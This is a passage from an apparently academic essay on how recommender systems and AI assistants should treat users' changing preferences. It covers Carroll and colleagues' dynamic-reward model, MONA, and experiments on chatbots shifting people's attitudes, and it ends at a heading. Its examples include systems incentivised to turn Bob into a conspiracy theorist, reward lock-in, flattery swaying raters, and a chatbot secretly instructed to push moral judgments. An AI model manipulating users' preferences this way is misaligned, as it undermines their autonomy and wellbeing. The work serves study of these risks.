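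In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a forward-looking side, "system 2". Suppose the city adds a feed of short clips from past events. While the resident's forward-looking side is still interested, each clip is worth v to her on average. Watching any clip means giving up W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. After each clip, there is a probability q that her forward-looking side wants another. Once it has had enough, she leaves unless the clip she just watched appeals to her impulsive side. If it does, she automatically watches one more. Each clip has this appeal with probability p, which they call its "moreishness".

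If she opens the feed, the expected number of clips she watches, T, and her expected net benefit, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the term with q covers the clips she wants to watch, and the term with p covers those she watches on impulse after she has had enough. The impulsive viewing adds to T but reduces S, because she gives up something else to watch clips that don't benefit her. If v is 2 and W is 1, the results are as follows.

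| Chance she wants another clip (q) | Moreishness (p) | Clips watched (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten clips may therefore bring her a large benefit or none at all, and an engineer who sees only its length can't tell which. If the city makes the clips more moreish, her viewing rises steadily until p reaches 5/6. Beyond that point her net benefit from opening the feed would be negative, so she stops opening it, and the engineers see her viewing drop suddenly from its peak to zero.

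Moreish content can benefit users. Suppose the clips that are hardest to stop watching are also more valuable to her, so that v = 2 + 2p. With q still at 0.8, her net benefit rises from 5 to about 9.7 as p approaches 0.68, then falls to zero at about 0.93, where viewing peaks. Removing everything moreish would leave her with just over half of the maximum benefit, and maximising viewing would leave her with none.

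Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out which situation a platform is in. It could ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. In the fourth row of the table, the resident wanted to watch five clips and watched ten. The platform could also insert a break, which makes little difference to people watching by choice but leads many watching on impulse to stop. Or it could check whether fewer people open the feed as sessions grow longer.

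All these tests measure how well the feed serves the user's forward-looking side. Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat that side's preferences as the user's "actual" ones, an assumption that behavioural data could not establish. It is plausible for crisps and late-night videos, but some people plan too much. A woman might fill every evening with self-improvement, go out to laugh with friends only on impulse, and reproach herself the next morning. A hedonist might say that her impulses are a better guide to how she should live.

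### Purified preferences

Behavioural economists face the same difficulty when people's choices are inconsistent. In one experiment, workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar to be delivered at noon a week later, and their choice depended on whether the researchers asked early or late in the afternoon. Many economists respond by purifying preferences, which means removing the errors and using what remains as a guide to welfare.

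*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2022) describes several versions of this method. Bernheim and Rangel's version, which Fumagalli relies on, keeps only the preferences that don't change with irrelevant circumstances. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein model the psychological factors that distort people's underlying preferences. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker designed their version mainly for professionals such as doctors, who act on behalf of their clients. They first fit a psychologically realistic model, which includes tendencies such as weighing losses more heavily than gains, to a person's hypothetical choices. They then use the model to work out what the person would choose if she maximised expected utility.

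Suppose a treatment is equally likely to add three good years to a patient's life or take away two. She counts each lost year twice, so she compares a gain of 3 with a loss of 4 and refuses. An analyst who removes the extra weight compares 3 with 2 and recommends the treatment. But the patient may not think she made an error. She may care more about keeping the years she expects to have than about gaining more.

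In 2016 Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, objected that purification makes sense only if each person contains an inner rational agent. This agent would have consistent preferences, which a psychological shell distorts before the person chooses, and the economist would try to recover them. They argued that no plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent, so economists have no such preferences to recover. Economists who adjust people's choices to fit a rational model are imposing the model's standards on those people.

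This objection counts against an engineer who says that the resident "really" wants the choir and that her clicks are misleading. She made both the bookings and the Sunday judgment, but she made the judgment in a different mood and with the whole calendar in front of her. If the engineer had asked her on Friday after a hard week, she might have given a different answer just as sincerely.

Hausman replied that economists can identify some purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one. He argued that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered that this reasoning makes sense only if an inner agent exists.

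Beck tries to break the deadlock by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. Procedural rationality requires a person to reach her attitudes by correct reasoning, and purifying preferences to meet this standard seems to require an inner reasoner. Structural rationality requires only that her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. For example, if she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her, she must also intend to choose fruit. Beck defines purified preferences as those of a structurally rational version of the person whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. An economist who purifies preferences in this way adjusts the person's existing attitudes so that they fit together, and needn't suppose that she has an inner reasoner.

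It isn't obvious why the preferences of a tidier version of someone should matter to the actual person. Beck answers by combining his account with the evidential view, so that the tidier version's preferences are only evidence of what is good for her. One might object that if a planner gives her an apple because her tidier self would want one, she may swap it for a chocolate bar. Beck replies that evidence about what is good for her doesn't settle what anyone should do about it, and that persuading her to want the apple might be wiser.

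The harder problem is that attitudes can be made consistent in more than one way. The woman in Hausman's example could give up either her preference for cake or her intention to stay healthy. Each is a single change, so neither leaves her obviously closer to her original self. Beck notes that dropping the intention to stay healthy would probably clash with many of her other attitudes, but he accepts that ties will often remain. He would break them with platitudes about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people. But if she consistently preferred cake and had no conflicting attitudes, her preference would outweigh the platitude.

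Now suppose the resident intends to return to the choir and believes she must keep her Thursdays free to do so, but also intends to book comedy on Thursdays. She can become consistent by giving up either intention. Her other attitudes may help to decide between them. If she has promised an old friend to come back and wants her son to hear her sing, only giving up the choir would create new conflicts. The engineers could then favour the choir without any view about whether it is better for her than comedy.

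If her other attitudes are evenly balanced, something else must break the tie, and no platitude settles whether a choir or a comedy night is better for someone. Beck thinks that defenders of his account may have to accept some minimal substantive claims about welfare, which some of them would rather avoid for the sake of neutrality. Minimal claims won't break many ties for an assistant that chooses between ordinary evenings.

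### Letting users set the weights

The city could instead give the resident three sliders to set how much weight her clicks, ratings and considered judgments each get. Engineers would then not have to decide which signal should take priority.

Researchers have built similar controls for social media. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that re-orders a user's feed on X according to 78 values, such as wisdom and imagination. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 2. The extension multiplies each rating by a weight the user has chosen, between −1 and 1, and adds up the results.

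The researchers randomly gave each of 257 people either the full library or one of six shorter lists. People whose shorter list included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among those with the full library. A post that strongly expressed equality would therefore gain 1.0 points with the first weight and 0.14 with the second. The weights differed significantly between the two groups for 18 values, and people with the full library gave 17 of them less weight or none.

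Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options replaced broad values with more precise ones, such as tolerance or compassion. If so, their feeds may have differed less than their weights did. In interviews, 10 of 12 participants preferred the full library. But the experiment shows that the weight someone gives to a value depends on which other values the designer offers.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed with sliders that let users weight ten or so basic human values. These weights are also stated preferences, with the usual weaknesses. The paper cautions that what people want to see in a feed may not match their personal values. Someone who cares deeply about tradition, for example, may not want to read posts about it. *Bonsai* (2025) lets users describe the feed they want in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed menu,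 but software then has to interpret the description.

The resident's settings may also conflict. On Sunday she puts most of the weight on her considered judgments, so the choir comes first. On Friday evening she is tired and moves the weight to clicks, which brings comedy back. The engineers can let the latest setting stand, as Sugden would, or delay each change, which favours the settings she chooses when calmer. Either way, they are choosing between her Friday and Sunday preferences, as they had to before they gave her the sliders.

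The sliders still improve matters, because they replace hundreds of hidden conflicts between clicks and judgments with one visible decision, which she can reconsider whenever she likes. If the city defers to her out of respect, it can reasonably just follow whatever she last chose. But it would need a standard of benefit to claim that the sliders make residents better off.

Many residents will never touch the sliders. Participants in the Alexandria experiment re-ordered their feeds about seven times each, but the researchers were paying them to try it. The city could set everyone else's weights to the average chosen by residents who do use the sliders. That rule doesn't require a view of anyone's good, but people who adjust a recommender probably reflect more on their evenings than people who don't, so their weights may suit the others badly. The city could also ask every resident to choose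 weights before it sends the first message, but the engineers would still have to choose for anyone who skips the question.

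## Why changing preferences leave the objective undefined

So far the engineers have treated the resident's clicks, ratings and considered judgments as facts about her that the assistant uses but doesn't change. But if the assistant recommends comedies all autumn and she comes to like comedy more as a result, the engineers have to decide whether it should serve the tastes she had in September, the tastes she has in December, or the tastes she would have had without its recommendations.

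In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that current methods leave this question open. They assume that the system knows exactly how its actions will affect what a person wants, so their argument doesn't depend on evidence about how often real systems change people's preferences. Even with such a system, they argue, designers must decide which of the person's changing preferences count before they can say what it should aim at.

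### Fixed and changing rewards

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, the situations that can arise, such as which events are on the calendar and which the resident has booked. It also has a set of actions, such as putting the choir at the top of her message. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. A reward function gives each step a number that depends on the current state, the action and the next state.

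A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon is the number of steps that count. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the horizon:

E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ].

Since there is only one reward function R, "best" has a definite meaning.

Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which includes the person's cognitive state, θ. This state covers anything that affects how she evaluates a step, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. The resident may have one reward function in September and another in December. Either function can score any evening, including those when her tastes will be different.

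A process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A policy that was best according to all of them would be the natural choice, but without one, the process doesn't determine what the system should do.

Treating θ as part of the state lets a single reward function cover every case, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which θ to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen a way to score whole histories, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, but the proof doesn't establish which way they should choose.

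θ can change without a change in someone's values. The resident may be tired of comedy after four nights. Carroll and colleagues leave it to designers to say which changes should count as changes in reward, because current methods for learning rewards from feedback rarely separate preferences from moods, beliefs and biases.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob starts out with no wish to see conspiracy theories. At each step the system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. His two reward functions are as follows.

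| | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system to leave him alone even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants it to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he has stopped believing them. Over three steps, natural Bob scores constant inaction at 30 and constant influence at −300, while influenced Bob scores inaction at −300 and influence at 300. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

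Suppose the designers score each step by the reward function Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Bob starts in his natural state, so the system receives −100 the first time it influences him and 100 for each step of influence after that.

| Steps | Doing nothing throughout | Influencing Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
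| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over H steps, doing nothing yields 10H and constant influence yields 100H − 200, and no mix of the two actions beats the better of these policies. Constant influence yields more when H is at least 3, so a system that plans that far ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the time.

Natural Bob's −100 is arguably too mild if the influence is going to last, since over 100 steps he would have to score the first step of influence below −8,900 to prevent it. But if he may adjust his score to get his way, influenced Bob may raise his own in response. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two could go on adjusting their scores in response to each other forever.

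The designers could instead use initial reward, which means learning Bob's reward function at the start and using it to score every later step. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system influences him at every step. If he then loses his beliefs by chance, it shows him conspiracy theories again and counts the step as +100, although Bob now scores it at −100.

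Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every year may not help, because each time the designers may find a conspiracy theorist who wants more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also give a more realistic example, a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have come to question them.

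### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy under that objective influences her. These definitions don't imply that the influence is harmful or that the system intends it.

Their Theorem 1 extends the conclusion from Bob's case to a broad class of simple processes. In these processes, a person has two possible reward functions, there are finitely many states, and nothing happens by chance. The system can move her from her original reward function to the other one, but nothing can move her back. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward after the move than any policy that never moves her. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises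 real-time reward will move her.

This happens because she objects to the change only once, while the gain recurs. Suppose a feed scores 10 per step with a user's present tastes and could score 11 with different ones, but the step that changes her tastes scores −1,000. Leaving her tastes alone yields 10H over H steps. Changing them at the first step yields −1,000 + 11(H − 1), which is more once H exceeds 1,011. If each post is one step, a feed that shows her 100 posts a day would reach that point on the eleventh day. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, since he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic works the same way.

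The theorem also applies to welcome changes in preferences. A music app that gives someone a lasting love of the piano can meet the theorem's condition as easily as a feed that leaves her hooked on gossip.

Shortening the horizon prevents some influence because the system has too little time to change someone or to gain reward from having changed her. It can also leave out the harm that influence does later. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets a high reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned, so later recommendations get less. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn how to make its users addicted.

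It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, by how much each was expected to add to the user's whole session. If engineers keep retraining such a system on the sessions its own choices produce, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually reach the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

### Eight objectives

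Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and also test them with an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

The table shows what each objective recommends for Derek, and for Bob if he starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps.

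| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Influence him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence him | Make him a poet, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
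| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the system hasn't changed how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

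Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommenders that plan ahead to maximise engagement come close to this objective. But the objective can go wrong even when a person's preferences all agree. Suppose a user scores a step at 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences her. Once influenced, she scores the same actions at 25 and 20. In both states she would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

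A hedonist who took these numbers to measure pleasure might accept that result. But the result depends on putting the scores from both states on one scale and treating the value of a period of life as the sum of the values of its moments, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

The argument for final reward is that people often judge things better in hindsight. But the system can influence the preferences they will judge with. Even over a single step, it does better to influence Bob, who will then score the step at 100, than to leave him alone, when he would score it at 10. It keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he makes his final judgment.

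Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery may already have swayed them. The comparison is somewhat strained, since it treats every word or part of a word as a separate step at which the rater's preferences may change. They add that if raters give feedback in many states of mind, the reward model may learn a blend of preferences that no person holds.

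Derek's case shows that counting only initial preferences can still leave a reason to change them. He initially wants a poet's life, but getting it makes him averse to it. He would then score −10 at every step for as long as the assistant kept him writing.

Carroll and colleagues call this outcome undesirable, though they allow that readers may disagree. A hedonist would probably agree with them. Someone who thinks a person's good depends on his ambitions for his life as a whole could reply that Derek never expected poetry to make him happy and wanted it anyway. So even judging that an objective has failed can depend on a view of what is good for people.

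Natural-shifts reward avoids some lock-in because it lets a person's standards change as they would have without the system. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the assistant had done nothing. It also recommends clickbait, because the user would never have become disillusioned without the system, and a user who isn't disillusioned always prefers clickbait. If Bob was going to become a conspiracy theorist on his own, the system would adopt a conspiracy theorist's standards.

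Under constrained real-time reward, the system must leave people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also rules out influence that people would welcome. A therapy chatbot couldn't help Charlie stop endorsing unhealthy thoughts, and the city's assistant couldn't send the resident a recording that rekindled her interest in the choir.

A myopic system can't plan to gain later from a change in someone's preferences. It can still change them by accident, as it does when it serves clickbait or sets Derek to work on his poems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. A myopic system is also less useful, because much good advice helps only over many steps.

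Designers who use privileged reward pick one reward function and score everything by it. They might pick a form of idealised preference, such as what the person would want if she were free of cognitive biases, or Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This objective is fine if the designers choose the reward function well, but how to do that was the original problem.

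Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy meets this condition if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the designers pick one that they can't improve according to one reward function without making it worse according to another. They never have to compare the strength of a preference in one state with its strength in another.

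In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided would be worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. Such cases may be rare, though. Natural Bob thinks doing nothing is best, so his veto blocks all influence, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings only inaction would be allowed.

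Versions of a person that will never exist also have a veto. If an assistant could turn someone into a recluse who objects to every recommendation, the recluse's reward function counts, even if the assistant would never do this. Making an assistant more persuasive can therefore leave it with fewer permitted actions, because it could create more versions of the person.

Designers also have to define "doing nothing". For the city, that might mean sending no message, listing events alphabetically or putting last year's favourites first, each of which would affect the resident's tastes differently. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

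These small invented cases show that each objective can fail or lead to excessive caution, but they don't prove that every possible objective must. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, as people do when they help one another.

### The same numbers with a different story

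A cleverer formula may not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana rates the trainer doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana rates doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and would want to be nudged even when tired.

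Diana's rewards are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her state just as they change his. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. An objective that depends only on the rewards and on how actions change people has to treat the two cases alike. If these intuitions are correct, it will get one of the cases wrong, and designers can't determine the right objective from the formal structure alone.

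A critic could say that the description is incomplete, and that designers could add to the model the fact that Bob comes to believe falsehoods and Diana doesn't. Carroll and colleagues answer that including everything relevant would be very hard for a system as open-ended as a social media feed, where any choice of content may nudge people towards some hobby or political party. Designers who added that fact would also be making a normative judgment that it matters whether a change in preferences rests on falsehoods.

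Another critic might reject the intuitions and hold that tired Diana is entitled to her evening on the couch. This critic would leave both Diana and Bob alone, and so can use one rule for both cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. Their argument works only against people who want to treat her differently from Bob.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgments shift over time. If someone's answers change because she is still working out what she thinks, designers should follow her later, better-formed judgments. If the changes are noise, designers should filter them out. To tell which is happening, they need to know what caused the changes as well as what the answers were.

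### Later formal work

*MONA* (2025) describes a form of myopic training in which the system learns only from rewards for its current step, while an overseer who thinks further ahead approves or disapproves of each action. The paper proves that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained this way has an incentive to control only those of the current step. Such a system would have no reason to influence Bob now to get high scores later.

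The overseer can also deal with clickbait by predicting that the user will become disillusioned with it and giving it a lower rating. But the theorem applies only to states the agent could use to raise its reward, whereas Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence includes accidental side effects. The overseer would also have to decide whether to approve of making Derek a poet.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2019 for another approach, in which someone whose values change chooses by a weighted average of her past, present and future values. If natural Bob and influenced Bob have equal weight, doing nothing averages −45 per step and influence averages 0, so the system influences him. It leaves him alone only if natural Bob has more than about 65% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's framework as progress, but note that it is unclear how to choose the weights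 in practice and that plans may become inconsistent if people revise the weights at every decision.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Pettigrew in arguing against assistants that freeze people's values. They model a population in which every user has an assistant that keeps a gradually updated estimate of her values. Experience draws her towards whichever values suit her circumstances, and the assistant draws her back towards its estimate.

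Suppose a user's preference and her assistant's estimate of it both start at 0 on some scale, and her circumstances change so that the value that suits her best moves from 0 to 1. Ignore chance and the influence of other people. If experience closes 10% of the remaining gap each month, her preference reaches 0.65 after ten months without the assistant. If the assistant also draws her preference 30% of the way back towards its estimate each month, while the estimate moves 10% of the way towards her current preference, she reaches only 0.33 in the same time.

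Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. This supports Carroll and colleagues' worry about lock-in and extends it to whole societies. But Tomašev and colleagues can count lock-in as a loss only because they stipulate in their model which values bring the most utility in given circumstances. They say they make no ethical prescriptions, and note that resisting a social trend may sometimes be morally necessary.

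Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model. They agree that it leaves alignment underdetermined, and criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real cases. Under their proposal, a system would maximise its best estimate of a person's "true experienced well-being" over time, within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict between different layers of her preferences, such as short-term wants and long-term commitments. Another caps how strongly she would, looking back from the end, reject what happened.

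Asking Bob to look back on the change wouldn't protect him, because by then he would approve of having become a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran also want limits that guard against manipulation and keep people's beliefs well grounded, which might protect him. But someone has to set those limits and say what true well-being includes. Kanwal and Tran say it includes both objective dimensions of flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, so their solution relies on at least an outline of a substantive theory of well-being.

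### What kind of choice designers have to make

If a system's actions affect what people want, telling the system to give people what they want doesn't define its objective. The designers have to decide which of a person's possible preferences count, or which ways of changing them are acceptable. That choice is normative because it determines how the system may treat people. Designers who leave it to the training method are still making the choice, but in a way that is harder to see.

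Designers can choose which of a person's preferences to follow without relying on a theory of well-being. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Designers could hold her to her original request on the grounds that she authorised the refusal, much as a client can bind a trustee. They could also have the assistant order the food, arguing, as Sugden might, that the choice belongs to whoever is choosing now. Neither argument requires them to say whether health or pleasure makes Alice's life go better.

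The designers could also protect Bob with a rule against misleading people that applies whatever he would think afterwards. The dynamic-reward model allows such rules because its reward functions can represent instructions or norms as well as a person's interests. The designers would still have to defend the rule, but they could appeal to honesty, as OpenAI could when objecting to flattery.

They have less choice of objective if they want to say that the system makes people better off. Carroll and colleagues observe that the right objective for maximising a user's welfare depends on what welfare is for someone whose preferences change. A complete record of Derek's preferences, before and after he takes up poetry, doesn't settle whether he is better off as an unhappy poet. Similarly, if the assistant has made the resident fonder of comedy, she may say in December that it has given her a wonderful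 winter, though in September she would have called the same winter a waste. To report a benefit to the council, the city needs a reason to trust her December verdict. It might look for one in how her taste changed, so that it doesn't have to judge whether comedy is good for her.

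## Experiments on whether AI systems change what people want

A city deciding how much to worry about preference shaping needs to know how often it happens in practice. Three claims are easy to confuse: that using an AI system changes what people want, that training rewards systems for making such changes, and that systems already in use choose what to say or show because it will change people. Each can be true without the next, just as a café's coffee can be habit-forming without the owner profiting from the habit, and he can profit from it without having chosen the beans for that reason.

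Recent experiments mostly test the claim about use and study chatbots that people consult about personal matters. They are therefore more directly relevant to the widower who might confide in the city's assistant than to the resident choosing between comedy and the choir.

### Whether using AI systems changes what people want

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which people described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, and told them which it was. The human listeners and the AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) had the same instructions to be supportive. Among the 944 people analysed, 70.1% of those who talked to an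 AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human.

Most of the gap between the two groups after the chat seems to come from people who warmed to talking to a stranger, rather than from the AI winning people over. By the paper's counts, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group already said they preferred an AI before the chat. Afterwards, that share had risen by about 2 points among people who talked to an AI and fallen by about 17 points among people who talked to a human. The comparison is rough because the questions before and after were worded slightly differently, and the study had no group without a conversation. People also answered straight after the chat, when it was fresh in their minds.

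Shi and colleagues also report a longer trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues, and could name both a chatbot and a human.

| Topics | Chose a chatbot, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
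|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Overall, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The free-choice group moved almost as far towards chatbots as the personal group, although emotional support made up only about 10% of its conversations, compared with 43% in the personal group. The paper's abstract nevertheless says preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group.

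Every group in the trial used a chatbot, but the non-personal group barely changed, so the time of year or the repeated surveys probably don't explain the shift. Dropout is a bigger concern, because the analysis includes only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly those who kept up the daily chats and completed the surveys. The groups also differed more at the start than random assignment usually produces (31.6% against 20.2%), perhaps because different kinds of people dropped out of each. The analysis adjusts for people's starting answers, but that may not remove every such difference.

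Some trials vary how a chatbot behaves. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, one had summaries of earlier conversations, and one had a summary of the user's answers to a questionnaire. On most measures, personalisation made no detectable difference. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.19 standard deviations. By the end, they were also more willing to say it is acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots.

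People in two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on collected data seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend, but this is a guess. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people's answers would have changed over the five days without one.

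*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans that included a group without AI. The other participants had 12 conversations about personal problems with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People are normally more inclined to take such problems to close friends and family than to an AI. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile. The researchers chose topics involving possibly unwise actions, such as neglecting sleep, where flattery was most likely to make a difference.

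In the longest of these trials, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted the model's internal calculations to vary how strongly it sought a relationship, for example by expressing emotion or taking a personal interest in the user. At the end of the month, people with a relationship-seeking version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with a relationship-avoiding one, by 5.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was largest at a moderate setting, because the most intense version put people off. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the researchers found no such effect a month later.

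These results concern whether people want to use AI, but two smaller studies tested whether chatbots change people's wider values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice on three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city his partner doesn't want to live in. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and didn't name any values in the instructions.

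After each dilemma, participants rated how closely they resembled descriptions of people with various values. Those who had chatted with an AI shifted towards personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. They shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others changed little. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, no significant difference remained between the groups. The chats took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time might explain some of the shift.

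A chatbot that tries to persuade may have a longer-lasting effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss them with a chatbot. For half the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below it. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

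The main worry about this result is regression to the mean. Someone who gives an act an unusually high rating, partly by chance, will tend to give it a lower one next time, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in that direction. The comparison cases don't rule this out, because their ratings started close to the middle of the scale, where regression would have moved them little. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses do rule it out. Even so, only 47 people returned after two weeks to re-rate the same cases they had argued about. They may have remembered a good argument about nepotism without changing their values more generally, so the result doesn't conflict with the rapid fading that Rahman and colleagues found.

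These experiments give good evidence that a few weeks of personal conversation with a chatbot can make people more willing to confide in one. The average changes are small to moderate. The evidence for lasting changes in wider values is much weaker, and comes from a chatbot instructed to persuade. Nearly all these results are stated preferences, so they don't show whether people changed their behaviour, for example by no longer phoning a friend. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently than they would at home.

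### Whether training rewards such changes

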